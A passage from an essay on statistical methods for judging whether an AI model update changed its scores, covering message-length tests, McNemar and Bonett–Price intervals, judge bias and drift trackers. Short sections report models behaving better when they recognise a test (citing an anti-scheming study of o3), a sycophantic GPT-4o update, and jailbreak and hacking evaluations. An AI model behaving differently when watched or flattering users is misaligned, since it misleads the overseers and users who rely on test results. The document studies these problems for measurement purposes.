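with θ = (*b* + ½)/(*n* + 1). The cell around θ has a width of √(12θ(1 − θ)/*n*). With a single discordant item that the old version wins, θ is 0.75 and the cell is 1.5 wide, although θ can only lie between 0 and 1. The formula treats that width as a probability of 1.5, which makes the statement of θ −0.41 nits long. With three items that all go one way, the cell extends from 0.54 to 1.21. In fact, whenever every discordant item favors the same version, the cell extends past 0 or 1, however many items there are.

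With 14 discordant items, the probabilities implied by these lengths add up to 0.89, below the limit of 1 for a real code. The sum exceeds that limit when there are four or fewer discordant items (1.365 with one, 1.140 with two, 1.054 with three and 1.007 with four). With five, it falls to 0.977.

Three items give the simplest example of the problem. The old version can win none, one, two or all three of them, and under a uniform prior these four counts are equally likely. No code can identify one of four equally likely possibilities in fewer than 2 bits on average, but the MML87 lengths for the counts average 1.92 bits.

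Disagreement counts this low are common. Two versions that each score 98% on 50 items can disagree on at most two of them. Kübler and colleagues found 1.3% disagreement between two identical runs, which would be one or two items in 100.

With fewer than five discordant items, the bound on misleading evidence no longer strictly holds. A single discordant item gives odds of 1.4 to 1 in favor of a change, whichever version does better on it, even though one coin toss provides no evidence about whether the coin is fair. With no discordant items, the formula contains the logarithm of zero, so a program needs a separate rule for that case.

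These errors are too small to create strong evidence, since no result with four or fewer discordant items gives odds above 3.3 to 1. They are also easy to avoid. The analyst can give each of the *n* + 1 possible counts the same probability, which produces a valid code whose probabilities add up to exactly 1. The odds in favor of a change are then

2ⁿ / [(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *b*)],

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. This is the exact Bayes factor for a uniform prior, and it takes no longer to compute than MML87.

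### How coarse the exact method is

Strict MML avoids these problems because it starts from an actual codebook, a short list of permitted estimates that the sender and receiver agree on. Each estimate covers a range of possible counts. Makalic and Schmidt list the best codebooks for 1 to 30 trials, assuming a uniform prior on the success rate.

For 10 trials, the best codebook has only four estimates:

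| Successes out of 10 | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 to 4 | 25% |
| 5 to 9 | 70% |
| 10 | 100% |

A version that gets 5 items right and one that gets 9 right therefore have the same estimated score. The mirror image of this codebook is equally good, but it assigns 5 right answers an estimate of 30% instead of 70%. With 7 items, only two estimates are possible, 21% and 79%. With 30 items there are six, and any count from 24 to 29 right gives an estimate of 88%.

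Using only four estimates shortens the message to an average of 3.65 bits. A single estimate of 50% for every result takes 5.01 bits, because it fits most results badly. Makalic and Schmidt report 9.84 bits for a codebook with a separate estimate for each of the 11 counts, but their formula gives 4.92.

They also report that, with five or more trials, the average MML87 codelength is within 0.1 bits of the strict MML average. The two can differ much more on a particular result. The best codebook for 14 trials has estimates of 11%, 50% and 89%, and it assigns the old version's 11 wins in the 100-item example to the 89% estimate. This gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for a change, compared with 2.7 to 1 by MML87. If the old version had won 10 items instead, the estimate would have been exactly 50%, and the odds would have been 2.1 to 1 against a change.

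The table gives new calculations for several splits, using the exact Bayes factor, MML87 and strict MML with a uniform prior. The odds favor a change unless marked otherwise.

| Split of the discordant items | Exact Bayes factor | MML87 | Strict MML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | even | 1.4 | even |
| 3 to 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 or 2.0 |
| 5 to 0 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 6 to 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 7 to 0 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
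| 11 to 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 to 10 | 3.7 for no change | 4.3 for no change | 2.7 for no change |

The 3-to-0 split has two values under strict MML because the two mirror-image codebooks give different results. An analyst could get either value by choosing which version to list first. The exact Bayes factor does not depend on that order, so it is the better choice for discordant items.

Strict MML is practical to compute for a single success rate, because an algorithm by Farr and Wallace finds the best codebook in time polynomial in the number of trials. For results in more than two categories, such as the four cells of a paired comparison, the known exact method takes exponential time. In *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length*, Makalic and Schmidt list finite-sample bounds as an open question, so an analyst with a small test has no general guarantee of how close an approximate codelength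 is to the exact one.

### How many items have to change

Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes at least seven changed items if all change in the same direction. Six give odds of 9.1 to 1. With one gain, it takes 10 losses, and with two gains, 12. Under the prior that allows only for losses, five losses and no gains are enough. With no gains, McNemar's two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires six losses in its exact form and five in its mid-p form.

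Evidence for no change accumulates even more slowly. If 20 discordant items split evenly, the odds in favor of no change are only 3.7 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 takes 156 evenly split discordant items by the exact Bayes factor, or 112 by MML87. If the versions disagree on 14% of items, as in the 100-item example, the test would need 800 to 1,100 items.

If the two versions disagree on no items, a test based on discordant items leaves the odds unchanged. The result still limits how much the true score could have changed, because that change cannot exceed the true share of items on which the versions disagree. With no disagreements on 50 items, that share is below 5.8% at the 95% level. With none on 21 items, possibly the size of Moonshot's hacking test, the limit is 13%.

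With so few prompts, error rates depend heavily on the decision rule. The table gives exact error rates for a test with 50 prompts. In the middle column, the two versions have the same true violation rate, but their results differ on each prompt with a probability of 6%, and either version is equally likely to be the one that commits the violation. In the last column, the old version never commits a violation and the new version does so 6% of the time.

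| Rule for reporting a change | False alarms | Real changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| MML87 message allowing for a change is shorter | 39% | 95% |
| Exact Bayes factor above 1 | 25% | 81% |
| McNemar mid-p below 0.05 | 0.9% | 18% |
| Exact McNemar p-value below 0.05 | 0.2% | 8% |
| MML87 message shorter by 2.3 nits | 0.04% | 3% |

Choosing the hypothesis with the shorter message produces a false alarm nearly two times in five. A large share of these false alarms come from comparisons with a single discordant item, which MML87 always counts as a change. Requiring a difference of 2.3 nits almost eliminates false alarms but misses 97% of real changes, even though the new version gives dangerous help on one prompt in 17. No rule based on these 50 prompts keeps both false alarms and missed changes low.

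Kotawala's resolution ratio is a quick way to see how far a test is from having enough items. It divides the number of items in the test by the number needed to detect a difference of the observed size 80% of the time at the 0.05 level. For three new violations in 50 prompts, the ratio is about 0.4, because such a test would need about 123 prompts. At a 6% violation rate, 123 prompts would produce about seven violations, the number needed for odds of 10 to 1. Even a statistically significant result can have a low ratio, such as about 0.5 for the HellaSwag comparison with a p-value of 0.049.

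### Simulations with 15 to 100 items

Kotawala's simulations used 500 items and true scores between 50% and 90%, so they did not cover the conditions of a small safety test. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested statistical methods under conditions much closer to those, to choose defaults for evalstats, a free package for analyzing evaluation results. Arawjo also studied errors by AI models that grade other models' answers.

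For right-or-wrong items, the simulated true scores ranged from 2% to 98%. The paired comparisons included very lopsided cases, such as one in which both versions pass 90% of the items, only one version passes another 8%, and both fail the remaining 2%. Arawjo varied how closely the two versions' results agreed, and simulated changes of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. Other simulations used graded scores, including distributions with many zeros or many perfect marks.

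Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full-benchmark score as the true score. One collection of results covered 15 models on one benchmark each, and another covered six models on up to nine benchmarks. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, partly because false alarms are hardest to control without losing statistical power when there are so few items.

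The table shows how often 95% intervals for a single right-or-wrong score contained the true score in the artificial data. The bootstrap interval comes from repeatedly resampling the observed results.

| Interval | 15 items | 100 items | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 72% | 91% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 91% | 17% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 91% |

The low coverage of the t and bootstrap intervals comes largely from tests with no errors or no successes. A version with a true violation rate of 2% has no violations on 15 prompts 74% of the time. Both intervals then contain only zero and miss the true rate. On samples from real benchmarks, they contained the true rate more often, about 86% of the time with 15 items and 95% with 100, because fewer of those scores were near a limit. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and advises against the bootstrap below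 100 items.

Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval for the difference between two versions' scores on the same right-or-wrong items. The method adds two imaginary items, one loss and one gain, before applying the usual formula, so the interval never has zero width. In the 100-item example, the interval for the fall in the score is 0.3 to 15.4 points. For the three new violations in 50 prompts, the interval for the change in the violation rate is −2.5 to 14.1 points. If the versions agree on all 50 prompts, the interval is plus or minus 5.3 points.

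The Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference in 98% of the artificial comparisons overall and in at least 92% in every scenario. The paired Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues proposed contained it in 97% overall, but in only 89% in its worst scenario. Arawjo preferred Bonett–Price for its worst-case coverage, its lower false-alarm rate and its speed. The difference between 92% and 89% is modest, since each scenario had only 300 repetitions. On the real benchmark samples, the two intervals scored almost the same on Arawjo's combined measure of width and accuracy.

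The evidence against a Bayesian approach is stronger for tests than for intervals. The table shows the false-alarm rates of four paired tests at a nominal 5% level and their average power across the two sizes of change.

| Test | False alarms, 20 items | False alarms, 100 items | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 0.3% | 1.8% | 28% |
| McNemar mid-p | 0.9% | 3.2% | 33% |
| Paired t-test | 1.9% | 4.2% | 37% |
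| Paired Bayesian test | 2.1% | 9.4% | 37% |

The Bayesian test's false-alarm rate rises with the number of items, although more data should make the test more reliable. In the real benchmark samples, the rate also rose, from 4.0% to 7.5%. Arawjo reports that the method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This may be caused by how the software fits the model. It takes 10,000 random draws from the prior, and as the amount of data grows, fewer of them fit the results well enough to count. If this is the cause, the fault lies in the computation, not in Bayesian inference. But with 100 items, the paired Bayesian interval still contained the true difference 96% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the test's high false-alarm rate.

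Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test for right-or-wrong items, although the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test (which uses the ranks of the differences) were slightly more powerful. One reason was that the Wilcoxon test disagreed with the Bonett–Price interval about significance roughly three times as often as mid-p did.

The paired t-test performs well, which is encouraging for message-length tests. The paired normal message-length test with a prior centered on zero would flag the same changes as the paired t-test when both have the same false-alarm rate, as in the two-sample case. The normal model's failures near a limit therefore seem to harm intervals and message-length odds more than a test with a well-chosen threshold.

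Graded scores are easier to handle when the results are paired. With 15 items, the ordinary t interval contained the true value 88% of the time for a single version's average and 95% of the time for the difference between two versions. Subtracting one set of scores from the other tends to make the distribution more symmetrical, so the paired normal message-length test is more reliable in this case.

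### What a simulation of the message-length tests would need

Arawjo did not include a message-length test, and Makalic and Schmidt simulated theirs only on normally distributed data. A comparable study would need to cover true scores within a percentage point or two of 0% and 100%, evaluations with fewer than 15 items, and versions that disagree on 1% to 20% of items. It would also need to include the two-sample test, the paired normal test and the discordant-item test, with the last computed by both MML87 and the exact Bayes factor. Each test should be run with several priors, including one based on the small changes that most updates produce.

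The researchers would have to decide in advance what result each test gives when there are no discordant items or every result is the same. Leaving those cases out would make the tests look better than they are, since such cases may be the most common ones when scores are near a limit.

Researchers should also break down the error rates by the number of discordant items. Under the shorter-message rule, MML87 reports a change whenever exactly one item is discordant, and an average over all comparisons could hide this. Alongside false alarms and power, they should record how often each test gives odds of 3 to 1 or more for no change when the score has in fact fallen, because a developer might rely on such a result to release a damaged version.

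For right-or-wrong items, most of this does not require simulation. A 100-item test has only 5,151 possible combinations of losses and gains, and a computer can add up their probabilities exactly, as in the table of decision rules above. Graded scores, repeated runs and groups of related items do require random simulation, which would need far more than 300 repetitions per scenario. With 300, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is too imprecise to check whether odds of 100 to 1 for a change occur no more than 1% of the time when nothing changed. With 100,000 repetitions, an estimated rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.03 points.

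## From a changed score to a changed capability or safety property

Even from a perfectly calibrated test, odds of 1,000 to 1 for a change apply to how two versions score on these items, with this prompt, scoring rule and surrounding software, not to the ability or safety behavior behind the score. To conclude that an update made the model more capable or less safe, a developer has to rule out everything else that could have moved the score. Adding items doesn't help with this, because if the difference comes from the setup, a larger test only makes it more significant.

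### Formatting errors that look like lost ability

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They found both large improvements and large declines, but the declines got most of the attention. Accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%. Both drops are too large to be explained by chance.

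The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study by Chen and colleagues had not measured ability. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running unedited, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so the score mostly showed which answer each version tended to give. After Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, the score fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a version would get by calling every number composite.

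In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) directly measured the effect of formatting in three newer OpenAI models. They sent each of 900 public test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times, with the same settings throughout. One of their three benchmarks, IFBench, uses 300 prompts to test how exactly a model follows instructions. It has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that forgives surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04.

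Each model gave 15,000 answers on IFBench. Between the two versions, correct answers fell from 9,696 to 9,111 and format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while wrong answers barely changed (4,528 and 4,534). The fall in the strict score is more than six times the standard error from run-to-run noise, so it is almost certainly real. It matters for a program that can only read the exact format, which will fail more often with Sol, but a person reading the answers will probably notice no difference.

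Message length can help here only if the analyst records the type of each failure, not just the total scores. The analyst can then compare a hypothesis in which only the format-failure rate changes with one in which every rate can change. On these counts, the narrower hypothesis would fit almost as well with fewer numbers to state, so it would give the shorter message.

### Losses behind a gain

Xu and Wu focused mainly on individual items. They counted an item as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and Fisher's exact test on the two sets of 50 answers was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many items. This correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, here to 5%. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and reran the whole analysis each time. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed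 items.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
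| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, improved results on some items and worsened them on others in every benchmark. A business whose work resembles the items with worse results could be worse off after an upgrade that raised all three averages.

Finding the affected items requires repeated runs. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per item from each version, the answer changed from right to wrong in 175 comparisons. Only 87 of these involved items that were reliably worse in the full data, and 8 involved items that were reliably better.

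These shares are not typical of all workloads, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores could still change. In their screening of MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 items qualified. They also queried the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's service during that time would look like a difference between versions.

### When an AI model grades the answers

Evaluators often use another AI model to judge open-ended answers. The provider of a hosted judge may update it between two tests, which can change the scores even if the tested model stays the same. To guard against this, evaluators can keep the old version's answers and have one judge score both sets. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, define a judge by its grading instructions, deployment and settings, and store the first score it gives each answer. Identical answers to a prompt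 then get identical scores, which cancel when the analyst subtracts one version's results from the other's. The method skips scores that would cancel. For two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scoring left after ordinary removal of duplicates. The method's error estimates leave out the variation between repeated calls to the judge, so they understate the uncertainty for anyone who might call the judge again.

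A fixed judge can still be biased, and good agreement with people is poor protection against false alarms. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores when the true scores were equal, so any significant difference was a false alarm. For scores on a 1-to-5 scale, false alarms were most common when agreement, by several measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". They returned to the nominal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but the false-alarm rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

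The likely reason is that agreement and significance tests respond to different kinds of error. Random mistakes by the judge lower agreement, but they also widen the standard error, so the significance test accounts for them. If the judge consistently prefers long answers, agreement barely falls, but the version that writes more gets an advantage. A message-length t-test on the same scores would be just as vulnerable to this bias, because it uses the same *t* statistic.

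A judge's bias can also hide a real change. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, new writing instructions improved a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge tended to give longer feedback higher scores, and it scored the new feedback 0.08 points lower on average over 60 items, even though its agreement with human scores was 0.83. Correcting the scores using 15 human-scored items per condition gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

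The correction, called prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's average over all the answers. In its simplest form, it then adds the average gap between human and judge scores on a random sample that people have also scored. The judge's scores still reduce the noise, and the human scores remove the bias. If people label *m* of *N* answers and the squared correlation between judge and human scores is ρ², the result is about as precise as

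*m*/(1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

human labels alone. With 50 labels, 1,000 answers and ρ² = 0.6, that is 116 labels. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per condition and warns against tuning the judge on the same labels that later correct it.

### Prompts and servers

Developers usually adjust their prompts to the version they already use, so a comparison with those prompts tends to favor the old version. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) calls this sensitivity to prompts "prompt brittleness". In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small model sorted the same 20 support requests with eight different prompts and scored between 35% and 65%. Much of that spread was noise, but the worst prompt showed up as inferior in 97% of 80-item samples. If the effect of an update varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison that uses one prompt has 4 points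 of uncertainty from the choice of prompt, however many items it includes. Averaging over ten prompts would reduce that uncertainty to 1.3 points.

The equipment that runs a model can also lower its scores. In September 2025, Anthropic said that three overlapping faults had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The other two caused errors in word choice when Claude ran on some of the company's chips. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

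That failure is not surprising, because the first fault could initially have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer. Under Kübler and colleagues' power formula, a test would need nearly 800 items to detect such a drop 80% of the time if no other result changed, and far more with ordinary noise. Users were right that the service had become worse, but the remedy was to repair the servers, not to retrain the model.

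A developer can often separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, for instance by running the old version with the new software. Customers may not have that option once a provider retires the old version. Xu and Wu published all their recorded answers, so other researchers can at least apply a different scoring rule without querying the models again.

### Changes that nobody was measuring

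On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering and eager to agree. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Even with perfect calibration and unlimited items, they would not have detected the change, because they compared the versions on other properties.

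In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) look for such changes without choosing the properties beforehand. They give two versions the same prompts, grouped by topic. One AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a difference between the versions. A second model, which isn't told which version wrote each answer, rates how well new answers fit that description. They then compare the two versions' ratings with a rank test, again using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

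When a model was instructed to adopt each of 36 personas in turn, the method found the added persona in every run. A second test compared Llama 3.1-8B with a version trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. On one collection of prompts, an average of 108 out of 135 proposed differences held up. Testing each proposed difference on prompts that were not used to find it is essential, because a search through enough answers will always turn up some apparent difference.

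### Models that recognize a test

Safety scores can also mislead because a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it does not recognize a test and never when it does. If an update raises the share of tests it recognizes from 20% to 60%, the measured violation rate falls from 8% to 4%, even though the model's behavior with real users may not have changed.

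*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that after OpenAI's o3 model was trained to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information, the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. That fall is far too large to be chance. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

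### One benchmark after another

Developers usually test each release on many benchmarks and reuse those benchmarks for the next. Makalic and Schmidt report a false-alarm rate of 10% for choosing the shorter message. At that rate, 20 independent comparisons have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one alarm when nothing has changed. At a 5% rate, the chance is still 64%.

Minimum message length can correct for testing many benchmarks by including the length needed to say which one changed. Identifying one of 20 equally likely benchmarks takes ln 20, or 3.0 nits. Stating a change must therefore shorten the rest of the message by at least 3.0 nits plus the length needed to give the size of the change. In a new calculation for the message-length t-test, with the default prior and 100 items per version on each benchmark, including the 3.0 nits reduces the chance of any false alarm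 across the 20 benchmarks from about 57% to about 2%.

The Bonferroni correction uses the same arithmetic, because dividing a probability by 20 adds ln 20 to its codelength. The two approaches are also similar when several benchmarks change. If every possible number of changed benchmarks is equally plausible beforehand, stating that number takes the same length in every message, so the length needed to state which benchmarks changed varies only with the list of names.

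| Benchmarks changed, out of 20 | Nits to name them | Nits per benchmark | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 0.025 |

In both columns on the right, the standard becomes less strict as more benchmarks change. Corrections can be stricter than necessary when comparisons share items, as pairwise comparisons of several versions do. For p-values from at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the dependence between tests.

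The permitted false-alarm rate can't be divided equally among releases if their number isn't fixed in advance. One solution is to give release number *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 1. This increases the saving in message length needed to report a change by 0.7 nits at the first release and 6.0 nits at the twentieth. The betting methods described earlier are better for checks within a single comparison.

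### Items that developers have optimized against

Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good candidate versions and keeps the one that scores highest on 100 items. With as much noise as in the running example, the winner will look about 5 points better than the average candidate. Such choices can be unreliable, as someone who picked whichever of Arawjo's eight prompts scored best on 20 items would have picked an inferior one 43% of the time. A correction for 20 comparisons accounts for this selection if the developer reports all 20 candidates.

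No correction works once the developer has trained on the items or adjusted the model until it passed them. The score on those items has then risen, so a test that detects a change is correct, but the items can no longer be treated as a random sample of the tasks that the score is supposed to represent. Adding 3 nits to name a benchmark, or dividing a threshold by 20, only guards against luck. Developers can also train on the items by accident. Dima and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the training data of many language models include common benchmarks.

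Fresh test items are the main defense against score gains that come from familiarity. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench but 39.0% on a rebuilt version that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new items may be harder, so the gap does not prove that the model had seen the old ones. Running the previous model on both sets would help settle this. If the update brought a large gain on the old items but little on the new ones, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

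Safety tests become less informative in the same way. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing and against new automated attacks. The old jailbreaks can show that a known weakness has not returned, but only the new attacks provide much evidence about weaknesses the developer has not already worked on.

Testing with old attacks can also overstate how much safer the new version is. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If some of the attacks were included because they worked on Sol, that selection lowers Sol's refusal rate, and a new version would score higher on them even if it were no safer in general.

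### Public trackers and their alarms

Some websites test hosted models continually to see whether they get worse while keeping the same name. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes one that covers 25 models. It runs programming tasks every four hours and reasoning and tool-use tasks once a day. The site applies the Page–Hinkley test, a method from industrial quality control, to each model and type of task. The test adds up how far each day's median score falls below the average so far, after subtracting a tolerance of 0.01. The site reports a decline when this running total rises more than 0.30 above its lowest point. For tool use, the rise must exceed 0.50 on three daily runs in a row.

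The constants determine which declines the site can detect. A new calculation, assuming scores from 0 to 1 and negligible daily noise, shows that a 5-point fall after 30 steady days would trigger the programming or reasoning alarm in about ten days. A 2-point fall would never trigger it, because the average drifts down to the new level before the total reaches 0.30. None of the 75 detectors had fired as of November 8, 2026, which is good evidence against large, lasting declines on these tasks since the detectors last restarted, but weak evidence against small ones.

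A separate hourly check looks for sudden collapses. It uses two fixed prompts and raises an alarm if the score has dropped by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. In a replay of past data, it caught all 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours. With the p-value threshold alone, checking 25 models every hour would produce about 180 false alarms a month (1% of 18,000 checks), and the 12-point minimum prevents many of these. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper on machine-learning monitoring in general, warns that frequent false alerts lead people to stop paying attention.

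The site also records clues about the cause of a decline. A new build identifier suggests that the provider has replaced the model. Longer answers or slower responses may mean that the provider is running it more cheaply, and more refusals suggest stricter safety filters. Instead of scores, Dima and colleagues compare features of the generated text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. Their method can show that a different model is being offered under the same name, but not whether it is better or worse.

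### A change that needs no test

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the institute's hardest hacking test so far. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all 12 successes among 15 runs would fall to GPT-6.2 Astra by luck is 1 in 455, so the number of nits would add nothing.

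The test conditions need much more thought than the statistics. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error could explain part of the absolute success rate, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference between models if Sol had the same head start.

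The 12 runs are also repeated attempts at a single item. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is very probably above 78%, but they don't show how much that rate would vary between networks. Evidence of a broader ability has to come from other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. Treated as separate samples, those scores differ by nearly six standard errors.

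On Zero Energy itself, both Astra models have perfect scores, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An analyst who tested only the success rate would find no change, because the test had no harder tasks that might separate the models.

An earlier result from the AI Security Institute does call for a test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. With a uniform prior on each success rate, the odds for a change are only 1.2 to 1. Counting only full completions discards a lot of information. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute recorded that the earlier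 version completed an average of 22, so comparing steps per attempt would probably be more sensitive.

### Claims that a version is no more dangerous

Developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model's test results and safeguards, and these increasingly compare one version with the last. The comparisons do not always include enough detail for a statistical test. Testing OpenAI's refusal figures of 91.5% and 59%, for example, requires the number of requests and some account of how the company chose them. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than Sol, based on a new suite of evaluations. A new suite avoids items that the developer has already worked on, but it allows a comparison only if both versions are tested on it.

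A model can be safer on one measure and more dangerous on another. Astra refuses more cyber requests than Sol but is much better at hacking when its safeguards are off. Whether Astra is more dangerous as released depends on how often users get past its refusals and what they can do then, so neither score alone is enough to judge this.

Some rules allow lighter checks for a model similar to its predecessor. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged that the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so its policy at the time did not require a full new assessment. It ran many of the tests anyway. The share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so the failure rate fell by more than half.

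The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar provision. A company that signs the code may skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". The company must also foresee no materially different risks and know of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that would increase the risk. These further conditions matter because, as the cases above show, models with equal scores can still differ in real ways.

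The code does not define a negligible margin. Without any margin, an unchanged model would score slightly higher on about half of its benchmarks by chance, and would pass all 20 in a set of 20 only about once in a million attempts. With a margin as wide as the statistical error, a company could pass more easily by running fewer items. If "negligible" means that the error must be small, say 1 point either way at the 95% level, comparing two versions whose results differ on 14% of items requires about 5,400 items per benchmark.
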